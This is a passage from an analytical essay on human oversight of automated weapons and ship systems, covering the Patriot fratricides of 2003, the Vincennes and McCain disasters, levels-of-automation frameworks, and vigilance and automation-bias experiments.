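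In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley calls the underlying mistake "undisciplined automation". Designers automate every function they can and leave the rest to the operators. Pedelty described nearly the same rule for autopilots in 1965. According to Hawley, Patriot's designers paid little attention to what the remaining tasks were or whether people could do them. Tests had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified aircraft, and the Army assumed, without checking, that crews would make up for it.

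The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, pointed out how rare real targets were. Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles during a month in which coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights. If the computer mistook one flight in 20,000 for a missile, a rate invented here for illustration, it would raise about two false alarms alongside the nine real ones. It would be right about 99.995 per cent of flights, but 18 per cent of its alarms would be false. The actual engagements by American units had the same proportion, with two friendly aircraft among eleven targets, although crews saw more false tracks than they fired at.

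The crews' readiness to fire also had benefits. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) reports that Patriot destroyed all nine missiles it engaged, while the Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success. Crews who hesitated more might have spared the aircraft but let a missile through.

The board wanted operators to have more involvement and control, along with new software, displays and training. Hawley quotes an extract from its classified report that called for a "man-in-the-loop" approach with "operator awareness". The board therefore attached conditions about what the operator would know, which official promises usually leave out.

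*Machine Failing* doubts that more control would have helped much, because the crews had so little time and information to overrule the computer. It blames the way the Army bought software. Raytheon built the system in a fixed sequence, and soldiers tried it near the end, when it was too late to change the basic design. The doubt about control is fair if a crew is given control and nothing else. But the British inquiry thought both a wider picture of the airspace and a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado, so a crew with more information and different training could have avoided the shootdown even with the same software.

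After the second shootdown, the Air Force allowed Patriots to fire only when its own controllers specifically authorised it. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that. Hawley thought the rule effectively took Patriot out of the fight, but Iraq fired no more missiles at Patriot, so nobody found out how much harm the rule would have done.

### A few seconds for C-RAM

The operator of C-RAM, the US Army gun that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds, has even less time. A mortar round fired at a steep angle may be in the air for about 30 seconds. The radar takes some of that time to detect the round and calculate its path, and the gun has to fire before the round gets too close, so the operator may have only a few seconds to authorise firing.

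The operator's question is easier, though. A mortar round follows a path that no aircraft would fly. The operator's main useful check is for friendly aircraft in the line of fire, and someone who has been following the traffic around the base may know the answer before the alarm sounds. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had several times as long, but they had to identify an unknown object and had almost no means of doing so. So whether an approval window is long enough depends on the particular check the person is there to make.

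### Lists and levels

Engineers had worked on how to divide tasks between people and machines for decades before 2003. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that listed what each did better. People were better at noticing faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, generalising from examples and exercising judgment. Machines were better at reacting quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, calculating, storing information briefly and doing many things at once. A designer could use the list to assign each task in a system to whichever did it better.

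The Fitts list compares the general abilities of people and machines. By that comparison, semi-automatic Patriot looks sensible, because the machine calculates the tracks and a person judges whether to shoot. But a person who is good at judgment in general may lack the information to judge well in a Patriot van. Fitts and his colleagues saw part of this problem, and warned designers not to assume that people could successfully monitor complex automatic machines and take over when the machines broke down.

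Thomas Sheridan, who described supervisory control, and William Verplank replaced the either-or choice with a scale in 1978, in a report on undersea robots. Later writers usually give it in this form:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
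| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then tells the person |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person |

Patriot is at about level 5 in semi-automatic mode and about level 6 in automatic mode, the same difference as between "in the loop" and "on the loop". The scale is finer than those labels because it also separates a computer that offers several options from one that recommends a single option. But it still gives each mode a single level, although Patriot's computer did several jobs.

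Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens dealt with this in 2000 by dividing the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out. A system can have a different level of automation at each stage. They told designers to ask first how a proposed level would affect people's workload, situation awareness, skills and tendency to overtrust the machine, and then how reliable the automation was and how much harm an error could do. They accepted a high level in the first two stages if the machine was reliable, but advised against highly automated decision-making where errors would do serious harm.

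The stages show how much of each 2003 engagement took place before anyone decided anything.

| Stage | Mainly done by | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Machine | Radar followed the aircraft, whose IFF equipment did not answer | Radar picked up a missile that did not exist |
| Analysing it | Machine | Computer matched the aircraft to broad criteria for an anti-radiation missile | Computer classified a ballistic missile, and operators took several reports of it as confirmation |
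| Selecting an action | People | Crew decided to fire, with about a minute to do so | Director ordered launchers to ready (Hawley) or ordered a launch (Central Command) |
| Carrying it out | Machine | Missile flew to the Tornado | Missile's seeker found the F/A-18 |

"In the loop" describes only the third row, but the errors began in the first two. CNA (2018), a research organisation that studies military operations, noticed a widespread belief in the UN talks on autonomous weapons that human control of the trigger pull was the "panacea". In both shootdowns, people were involved at or just before the trigger pull, but they had already accepted a false description of the target.

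Hawley similarly divides a Patriot engagement using Boyd's four steps. The radar observes and classifies the object. People then orient by adding outside information and context, and decide whether the object is hostile and whether to engage it. Finally, the system acts by firing, though a person can still abort the missile in flight. Under this division, the crew contributes most by orienting, but the crew that shot down the Tornado had very little to contribute because it had poor communications and had trained against generic threats.

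Using the four stages to divide the work would not have prevented the shootdowns without good testing. Patriot's semi-automatic mode follows the 2000 advice fairly well, because it automates much of the first two stages and leaves the decision to a person. The advice fails if the analysis is less reliable than designers think, or if they know it is unreliable and do not fix it, as happened with the errors that Patriot's tests had revealed.

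### Objections to dividing the work

In 2012 the Defense Science Board told the Pentagon to stop using levels of autonomy to guide design. The board argued that the levels encouraged people to think of a vehicle as having a single level, and of autonomy as handing a whole task to a computer. A drone may take off by itself, follow a pilot's commands near a target and fly home by itself, so a single level describes the whole mission poorly. The board wanted designers to state which mental tasks the person and the computer would each do, how this would change during a mission, and how it would differ between roles such as operator and commander. This improves on the levels, but designers still start by dividing tasks between person and computer. Hawley liked the report but thought that it and others like it underestimated how hard it is for people to do their share.

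Sidney Dekker and David Woods rejected the division itself in a 2002 paper. They thought that allocation lists treat a machine as a substitute that can take over one task and leave the rest of the work unchanged. In their view, automation changes the work and creates new human strengths and weaknesses, often unexpected ones. When Patriot's computer took over identifying objects, for example, the crew gained the task of judging when the computer was wrong, which neither the Fitts list nor the ten levels includes.

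Dekker and Woods made the same complaint about the four stages, which they thought gave designers a false sense of precision. But Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had offered the stages as a starting point and had told designers to check the effects on people before settling on a level of automation. Later experiments support part of their model, since people tend to cope worse with failures when a machine has been choosing actions than when it has only been analysing information. Joost de Winter and Dimitra Dodou defended even the Fitts list in 2014, arguing that it has lasted because it is simple, general and roughly right. The list is probably useful for rejecting bad ideas, such as having a person calculate a missile's path by hand, but it is much less useful for designing the work that the person and the machine have to do together.

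Unlike the rule that produced the leftover tasks, a design standard from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, lets designers automate a function only if this improves the system's performance without reducing human involvement. Under such a standard, Patriot's designers would have had to ask what the crew would lose. The standard may be too strict for defence against a large missile attack, where involving a person in every step could be fatal.

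### Designing for interdependence

Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues proposed another method, coactive design, in 2014. A designer asks what the person and the machine each need from the other while they work. Each should be able to see what the other is doing and why (observability), anticipate what it will do next (predictability) and influence it (directability).

In the Tornado case, observability might mean showing the crew why the computer had chosen the symbol. The screen could have shown that the object was descending, that it had not answered one IFF code and that the battery could not check the other. In the F/A-18 case, predictability would mean warning the crew that returning a launcher to ready would make it fire at once. Directability might mean letting the crew order the system to keep tracking an object and hold fire until the last safe moment, unless its path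 changed first.

Hawley similarly complained that Patriot's automatic mode was nearly all or nothing. It had few "decision leverage points", places where an operator could influence the computer's reasoning without taking over completely.

Johnson and colleagues used their method on a team's robots in competitions run by the Pentagon's research agency. The team did well, but this doesn't show how much the method contributed. A robot opening a door also has more time than a Patriot crew. An explanation on a screen takes time to read, and Hawley accepts that operators who supervise too closely could be overwhelmed in a mass attack. Some of the human work therefore has to happen earlier. The British inquiry's remedy was to fit the computer's criteria to Iraq's weapons, which somebody could have done before the war, with days to think.

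The Army later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. Armed Forces Journal describes it as having the same effect as standby without the drawbacks. The setting puts the operator in the loop and makes clear what the operator is agreeing to. Instructors also began teaching crews how to question the computer's identification. These improvements suggest that moving a person into the loop can make a real difference.

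But they did not solve the problem. In 2006 the Army tested new Patriot software, along with a new centre meant to give commanders a better picture. Hawley found that friendly-fire errors like those of 2003, and the conditions that led to them, were still "all-too-frequent". He blamed much of this on poor training of the crews in the test. In 2017 he wrote that similar errors still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

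### The same problem in 2025 and 2026

When the Army asked for Hawley's help in 2004, its air defence commander described the crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave a similar description after Patriots defended Al Udeid air base in Qatar against Iranian missiles in June 2025. In TWZ's *Largest Patriot Salvo In U.S. Military History Launched*, he asks people to imagine a tactical director aged 25 or 26 who has spent years in the region, always preparing for a day that might never come. The crew's success at Al Udeid shows that people can act after a long wait, but the attack was real, so it does not show whether they would have recognised a false one.

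In another misidentification, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea on 22 December 2024, destroying one and narrowly missing the other. The Navy released its investigation a year later. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) reports that nobody died. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, many problems contributed to the shootdown, some of them systemic.

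The Gettysburg carries Aegis, the Navy's air defence system. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had compared the Navy's use of Aegis with the Army's use of Patriot to show that organisations can use similar technology very differently, and that doctrine and training can build automation bias into a system. It also warned that accidents remain possible under stress even where an organisation tries to prevent the bias. The Gettysburg accident is consistent with that warning, but one accident cannot show which service's approach is safer.

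*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), applies this kind of evidence to newer AI. It argues that autonomy is most valuable where communications fail and decisions have to be quick, but that in the same conditions the AI is most fragile, automation bias is strongest and nobody is available to step in. ARI therefore wants Congress to set a legal minimum of human involvement in decisions to use lethal force. The Tornado shootdown is a difficult case for that proposal. The crew's launch would have satisfied a law that required only a human decision to fire, so the minimum would also have to cover what the person knows.

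ARI also argues that machine-learning systems fail differently from older rule-based ones, partly because it is harder to see how they reach their results. The British inquiry could examine Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile and conclude that they were too broad. If a learned classifier had made the same mistake, there might have been no written criteria to examine, and the crew would have had even less basis for questioning the result in the minute they had.

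## The warships Vincennes and John S. McCain: displays and controls

In 2003 the Patriot's computer misidentified two friendly aircraft, and the crews accepted the result. The computer on the cruiser USS Vincennes, by contrast, correctly recorded an airliner's height and identification code in 1988, but the crew believed they were facing a diving fighter. In 2017 sailors on the destroyer USS John S. McCain thought their steering had failed when it was working. People were fully in charge on both ships, but both disasters depended a good deal on what their screens and controls showed them.

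### Seven minutes near the Strait of Hormuz

On the morning of 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Airliners and the Iranian air force shared the nearby airport at Bandar Abbas. Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from there 27 minutes late and flew towards the ship. Seven minutes after take-off, Captain Will Rogers turned a firing key. Two missiles hit the Airbus and killed all 290 people aboard.

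Like the Gettysburg in 2024, the Vincennes carried Aegis, which could track many aircraft at once but could not tell their type, so the crew had to judge it. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's inquiry. His report, *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), compared the ship's data tapes with what crew members remembered.

| Distance from the ship | Height on the tapes | Heights crew members remembered |
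|---|---|---|
| 22 nautical miles | 9,200 feet | 10,300 feet |
| 15 nautical miles | 11,000 feet | 11,000 feet (one sailor), 7,700 feet (another) |
| 10 nautical miles, at launch | 12,950 feet | 10,000 feet and falling (one sailor), 7,800 feet (another) |

The tapes show the Airbus climbing steadily from take-off until the first missile hit it, and flying at about 380 knots near the end. The ship's crew reported afterwards that they had shot down an F-14 descending through 7,800 feet at 445 knots. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, passed on a similar account to the public. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe first said that the aircraft was diving and was outside its normal air corridor, when it was actually climbing and inside the corridor.

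The Airbus passed through 7,800 feet as it fell into the sea, 33 seconds after the missile hit. Fogarty concluded that one supervisor had misremembered this figure as a reading from before the launch. Others may have done the same, so the remembered heights are weak evidence of what people saw on their screens at the time. But Rogers gave the reported descent as one of his reasons for firing, so somebody must have told him about it beforehand.

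### How the airliner became an F-14

The mistake about the aircraft's identity came first. Civilian and military aircraft both answer identification signals in Mode III, while only military aircraft answer in Mode II. Flight 655 gave the same Mode III code throughout. But the sailor responsible for identification used a separate device to query aircraft, and it briefly showed a Mode II code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. He announced a possible F-14, and another operator put the label "F-14" beside the aircraft's symbol on a large shared screen.

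Fogarty thought the device had probably picked up a different aircraft. When an operator selected an aircraft, the device checked for replies from around that aircraft's distance, an area operators called the range gate. The symbol on the screen moved as the aircraft flew, but the gate stayed in place unless the operator moved it by hand. The sailor had left Flight 655 selected for almost 90 seconds, so the gate was still near the airport after the Airbus had flown several miles. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far that day, and a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas could have replied. Nobody established which aircraft it was. The main Aegis system never recorded a Mode II reply from the Airbus.

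The crew had been calling the aircraft an F-14 for about a minute when one officer stood up and told Rogers it was possibly a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to show he had heard.

A change of track number may have added to the confusion. Warships that share radar data give each object a number, and the Vincennes first reported the airliner as 4474. The airliner's number then changed to 4131, and 4474 became the number of another aircraft 110 miles away. Some later writers have suggested that Rogers asked about 4474 and heard about the wrong aircraft. The tapes don't show this, but they do show that one operator called up 4474 for five seconds about two minutes before the launch. That aircraft was flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 in the ship's report. This may be a coincidence. Fogarty ruled out two aircraft having shared the number 4131, but somebody could still have used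 the old number.

### Reading the height

Rogers and his senior officers sat in front of four large screens, each 42 inches square. The screens showed every track as a symbol, with its course and speed, but could not show its height. Height appeared only as a number on a small read-out at each console, for whichever aircraft the operator had selected. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing, an operator had to read the number, remember it and read it again. Rogers did not normally use his own read-out because he thought his operators were better trained to read it. He had his large screen set to show the gunboats.

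He therefore depended on what people told him over a crowded voice circuit. The main reports that the aircraft was descending came from the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer whose own read-out would have shown it climbing. He was worried that the officers had forgotten about the aircraft and called out updates whenever there was a gap on the circuit. By the end he was shouting.

Fogarty suggested that the coordinator might have called out only distances, which listeners took for heights, or misread his display and swapped the two. This is plausible, because in the last minute or so the distance fell from 15 miles to 10 while the height rose from 11,000 feet to nearly 13,000. Somebody who heard "twelve" and then "eleven" could easily have thought the aircraft was coming down. The coordinator remembered a height of 10,000 feet at a distance of ten miles. This doesn't prove that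 he mixed up the numbers, but an arrow for "climbing" on the display would have made the mistake much harder to make.

### Stress and expectation

Because the memories differed so much from the tapes, Fogarty asked for a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who arrived after the hearings had closed. They thought the coordinator's reports could be explained by "scenario fulfillment", in which someone already convinced of a story may unconsciously reject information that doesn't fit it and misperceive other information as fitting. The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence reports had warned of one around the 4 July holiday, Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and an Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS Stark by mistake the year before. The crew were also under great strain. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and the ship turned so hard at 30 knots to bring the other to bear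 that books and equipment fell off the desks.

Boyd drew the same effect as the arrow from orientation back to observation. Expectation also explains why the errors were mostly in the same direction, which stress alone does not. A crew that was only under stress might have misread the airliner as higher or slower about as often as lower or faster. But the specialists inferred the distortion from the same mismatch they were trying to explain, so their diagnosis is hard to test.

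Sailors on the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, also tracked the aircraft and saw it climbing. Two of them took it for a regular flight carrying pilgrims, and the captain judged that it was no threat to his ship. So people could reach the right answer from the available data. But the Sides was not fighting gunboats, and the aircraft was not flying straight at it, so comparing the two ships cannot separate the effect of stress from the effect of the displays or the mistaken Mode II report.

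Senior officers disagreed about how much the false height mattered. General George Crist, who led US Central Command, thought the last report that the aircraft was descending might have been pivotal, and pointed out that Rogers's air defence adviser could have seen it was climbing by glancing at the read-out in front of him. Crowe thought the correct height would probably not have been decisive, because an unidentified aircraft from a partly military airfield was coming five or six miles closer every minute and ignoring warnings in the middle of a battle.

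Crist's view seems better supported. Rogers had told his superiors that he intended to fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away, but when it reached 20 miles he waited, because the ship had detected no fighter radar. He was still open to evidence that the aircraft was not attacking, and a clear report that it was climbing would have provided it. Fogarty also thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on Aegis data.

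The Vincennes therefore counts against the assumption that human judgment will correct a machine. The machine's data were right, and Rogers already had all the authority a human in the loop could have, so a rule requiring a person to approve the launch would have changed nothing.

Fogarty recommended letting crews show height on the large screens, and looking for a way to make the range gate follow the selected aircraft. Crowe wanted the screens to show whether a contact was ascending or descending. He and Frank Carlucci, the defence secretary, had tried to follow a partial reconstruction on an Aegis mock-up, and thought a captain needed some way to separate crucial information from the rest. Carlucci said the Navy would modify the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

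### The McCain loses its steering

The McCain collided with the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait at 5.24 in the morning on 21 August 2017. Ten McCain sailors died and 48 were injured. A sailor steering a ship is in the loop in the engineer's original sense, turning the wheel, watching the heading and correcting it. The accident shows how controls can break that loop without the sailor understanding why. It involved neither AI nor weapons, so it cannot show how people respond to a computer's recommendations or decide whether to fire.

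The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, outlined the events in *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019). As the ship entered the strait, the helmsman was controlling both steering and speed. The captain ordered a second sailor to the lee helm, the station beside the helmsman. The crew meant to transfer only control of the propellers to that station's touch screen, but somebody transferred the steering as well.

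This was possible because the steering was in backup manual mode, which let another station take the steering without the helmsman's agreement. The usual computer-assisted modes had a safeguard against accidental transfers. The crew had chosen backup manual mode to get more intuitive control, according to Naval Technology, but it made it easier to lose control altogether.

The helmsman found that the ship no longer responded to him and reported that he had lost steering. He did not know that control had been moved to another station. The ship needed some right rudder to stay on course, but nobody ordered it because the crew believed the steering had failed. The ship began to turn left, towards the tanker's path.

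Then the crew tried to slow down. The touch screen had a separate throttle for each of the two propellers, and a sailor could link, or "gang," the throttles so that they moved together. They were not linked, and the sailor at the lee helm slowed only the left propeller. The right propeller kept pushing, so the ship turned left faster.

Sailors at a third station, in the stern, took over the steering to help. According to the Naval Safety Command, the sailor taking over did not know that the control there was already set to 33 degrees of left rudder, and the rudder swung hard left. Control changed hands several more times. During about three minutes of confusion, the bridge crew did not notice that the ship was crossing in front of the tanker.

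The steering worked throughout. According to the NTSB's findings, reprinted in the boating magazine PassageMaker, pressing an emergency override button on the bridge would have given the crew back their steering, and doing so when the problem began would probably have prevented the collision.

### The crew, the screen or the Navy?

In its first public report, in November 2017, the Navy blamed the crew. DiNapoli quotes the report's conclusion that the collision came mainly from "complacency, over-confidence and lack of procedural compliance". The Navy charged the captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, with homicide and a chief petty officer responsible for training on the navigation system with dereliction of duty. Sanchez pleaded guilty to negligence in May 2018, as Professional Mariner reported.

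In 2019 the NTSB found that the design of the touch-screen system "increased the likelihood of the operator errors that led to the collision". It reasoned that transferring each propeller's throttle separately was "unnecessarily complex", and that the sailor could not feel on a touch screen that the two throttles were in different positions (Schogol, 2019, *Navy putting physical throttles on destroyers*).

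People who cite the McCain as a case of bad design often leave out the NTSB's finding on probable cause, which was that the Navy had not supervised the ship effectively, leaving it with poor training and inadequate procedures. The NTSB did not include design in the probable cause, and it listed operating in backup manual mode only as a contributing factor. One of its seven recommendations is that the Navy follow a design standard when it modernises such systems. The others are about instructions, training, radio use and rest.

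*U.S. Navy destroyers without physical throttles?*, published on the marine electronics site Panbo, argues from this that touch-screen throttles were not a major factor. The findings give this view a good deal of support. The ship's written procedures did not explain how to transfer control between stations, and its training did not ensure that sailors could do it. The sailors on watch, particularly the one at the lee helm, were badly short of sleep. The captain also reassigned the controls when the ship was already close to others. A rested crew who had practised the transfer would probably have managed it with the same screens.

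The bridge system had also run for years without a major incident, according to a gCaptain article that criticises its design. That record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because if steering moves to the wrong station in open water, somebody moves it back and may never report it. To find out how dangerous the design was, the Navy would need to count the accidental transfers on other destroyers, including those that caused no harm.

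Training and design are also hard to separate as causes. With an ordinary ship's wheel, anyone on the bridge can see, without training, who is steering. When a screen hides this, the Navy has to teach every new crew how to check. The NTSB was right to blame the Navy for not doing so, but better controls would have left less to teach. A later Navy investigation, which DiNapoli also quotes, partly supports this point. It described a tendency among designers to add automation to save money, for instance by reducing crews, without considering how it would affect people trained on older equipment.

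### Levers instead of glass

After the collision, the Navy asked its crews about the controls, and they overwhelmingly preferred physical ones. Rear Admiral Bill Galinis, who oversaw the Navy's ships, called the helm controls "just overly complex" and put them in the category of "just because you can doesn't mean you should", according to the Washington Examiner's *Navy to remove touchscreen controls from destroyers*. He explained in USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019) that no Navy specification covered bridge design, so shipbuilders had a lot of say in it, and they wanted to use new technology.

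The Navy had planned to phase out physical controls but then decided to add throttle levers to the destroyers with the touch-screen system, starting with USS Ramage in the summer of 2020. Anyone on the bridge can see whether two levers are in different positions, and a lock can hold them together.

Throttle levers work well for the problem of mismatched propellers, but they don't show which station has the steering, which is where the trouble began. To address the steering problem, the NTSB recommended keeping ships in the computer-assisted modes except in an emergency, and writing down how to transfer control. The more automated mode was the safer choice in this case, which counts against the assumption that a manual mode gives a person more control.

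### The moral crumple zone

The McCain's crew might seem to be a moral crumple zone. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Elish (2019) uses the term for operators who absorb the blame when a system fails, even though they had only limited control over what went wrong. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the operator's expense.

One of her main cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the aircraft. One of them pulled the nose up so far that the wings lost lift. Neither pilot could feel the other's movements through the controls, so one pushed forward while the other pulled back. Later the wings' angle to the airflow became so extreme that the computer treated the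 readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again.

American news reports concentrated on the pilots' errors. Elish thinks the rules for certifying autopilots encourage this. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it hands over control in the approved way, even if the pilots are then badly placed to use it. If the plane then crashes, the failure can only be attributed to the pilots. She therefore thinks a moral crumple zone is more than ordinary scapegoating, because the way people build and regulate the system makes the operator likely to be blamed.

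Elish expects moral crumple zones mostly in the immediate aftermath of highly publicised accidents. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while its screen indicated that it had delivered no dose. The problem emerged slowly, and the technicians had no way of seeing it. The press and the courts concentrated on the machine and its manufacturer rather than on the technicians.

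The McCain case fits that timing well. The Navy blamed the crew within three months, while the NTSB took nearly two years to publish its findings on design and oversight. DiNapoli quotes a news report that nobody responsible for developing or introducing the bridge system had faced any known consequences. Still, the crew had more than minimal control of the ship. They had working steering and an override button, and Sanchez chose when to rearrange the controls. They lacked a clear indication of where control had gone and the training to find it.

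The Vincennes fits the pattern Elish describes less well. When parts of Fogarty's findings leaked in 1988, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the blame had fallen on the operators and not on Aegis, as in Elish's pattern, but the operators were not punished. Fogarty recommended no discipline, and Crowe put the main responsibility on Iran for letting an airliner fly into a battle. Crist censured the air defence adviser for passing on the height without checking it, but Carlucci had the censure withdrawn. In the end, neither Aegis nor its operators were officially blamed, although Fogarty found a range gate and a screen that needed changing.

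## Experiments on people who monitor or check machines

Experiments separate the causes of error better than accidents do. Experimenters can give many people the same task, change one thing, such as the length of the watch or the source of the advice, and count the errors, whereas nobody can rerun the Vincennes shootdown with a "climbing" arrow on the display to see whether Rogers would still have fired. But the experiments are less like war than the accidents are, because most participants have been students or members of the public sitting at a screen.

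### Watching for something rare

This research began in the Second World War. British airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the blips of German submarines. Although they were trained and motivated, they missed more blips the longer they watched. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Research Council, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

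In Mackworth's clock test (1948), a pointer moved round a blank dial in small jumps, one a second. Twelve times in each half hour it made a double jump, which the person watching had to report. Detections fell by about 10 per cent in the first half hour and then more slowly for the rest of a two-hour watch. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and later experimenters, using many other tasks, usually found that it was complete within 20 to 35 minutes.

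Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent this decline. Psychologists at Dalhousie University describe the results in *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research. A telephone call during the watch, a half-hour break, or telling people how well they were doing reduced or eliminated the decline. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. In 1958 another psychologist, Jenkins, interrupted people for 30 seconds every five minutes, and their performance declined much less than that of people who watched without a pause.

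Someone who reports fewer targets may have become worse at seeing them, or more reluctant to report anything doubtful. Researchers can use signal detection theory to separate these explanations by also counting false alarms. They measure sensitivity as d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of targets the person reports, F is the share of non-targets the person reports as targets, and z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve.

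Suppose a watcher starts by reporting 80 per cent of targets and 5 per cent of non-targets, which gives a d′ of about 2.5. An hour later she reports only 70 per cent of targets. If her false-alarm rate has fallen to 2.6 per cent, d′ is still about 2.5, so she can tell targets from non-targets as well as before but requires more evidence before she reports one. If her false-alarm rate is still 5 per cent, d′ has fallen to about 2.2, so she has become worse at telling them apart.

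Two teams did this calculation in 1963 and disagreed. Broadbent and Gregory found greater reluctance to report targets, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. A third possibility is that people stop looking at the screen for a while, and so neither report targets nor raise false alarms. The Dalhousie reviewers think such lapses are hard to tell apart from a mixture of the other two effects. The difference matters for weapons because greater reluctance would be dangerous in someone watching for missiles, but might have helped the Patriot crews of 2003, who fired on false alarms.

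The half-hour limit does not hold for every monitoring task. Jerison had people watch three displays at once and found that their performance declined from the first signal. Adams and his colleagues used between 6 and 36 signal sources and found little or no decline over several hours, although people missed many signals throughout. *Vigilance and Target Detection* does not resolve this conflict. Depending on the task, a person on the loop may therefore become a poor safeguard after 20 minutes or be equally poor throughout.

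### Taking over after a failure

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge applied this research to people who supervise automatic factories and power plants. She complained, as Hawley later did about Patriot, that designers leave people whatever they cannot automate. One such task is watching for rare failures, which Mackworth had shown people do badly. Another is taking over when a failure occurs, which requires skills the operators no longer practise. Operators get less practice as automation improves, so Bainbridge thought the most successful systems might need the most spending on training.

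Bainbridge also argued that if designers use a computer because it can weigh more information faster than a person, someone checking its decisions cannot redo the work in the time available. They can only judge whether the answer looks acceptable. She was reasoning from industrial experience and other people's experiments, and did not test this herself.

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of the argument in 1995. Participants made navigation decisions for a car journey with help from an expert system, a program that recommends choices. The help ranged from none to full automation. In the intermediate conditions, the program recommended a choice or acted unless the participant objected. Then the program failed and the participants had to decide alone.

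In Endsley and Kiris's experiment, people who had worked with full automation took longer to decide than people who had worked without help. They had noticed individual facts about as well as the others, but they understood less of what those facts meant. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from working out a problem to watching a program do it. The loss was smaller when people had kept some control over the decisions.

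This last finding supports officials who promise a human in the loop, because it suggests that people who have to choose stay better informed than people who only watch. But a car journey gives people time to think, and the participants knew when the program had failed, whereas a Patriot crew has to notice the failure first.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Automation bias is a different problem, in which the machine is still working but gives a wrong answer. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) describes an experiment on it with 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

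Each participant had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy, using features such as the shape of the wings and tail. They did five practice rounds with no time limit, then ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds and could see only part of the aircraft. After answering, they received advice in most rounds, which was right or wrong at random. The advice came from either an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst, described as having had extensive testing and training or as still going through it. Participants could then change their answer.

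People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. How often they did so on AI advice varied with their knowledge and use of AI. With the other measured characteristics held constant, the rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident.

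The curve measures how much people relied on the advice, not automation bias, because it includes people who used the advice well by changing a wrong answer to a right one. The participants also got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right on average, when guessing would have given 2.5, so they had little reason to prefer their own answers to anyone else's. Those who got every practice round right changed their answer on AI advice 18 per cent of the time, against more than 25 per cent for those who got none right. Experts in identifying aircraft might do so even less often.

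### The West Point cadets

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

| | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the survey | 2025 | 2022 |
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
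| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all the rounds counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice when they received it (adjusted for differences between the groups) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, as a share of all the rounds counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. They were more positive than the public about AI's benefits, but also more worried about its dangers. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the public clearly tended to agree.

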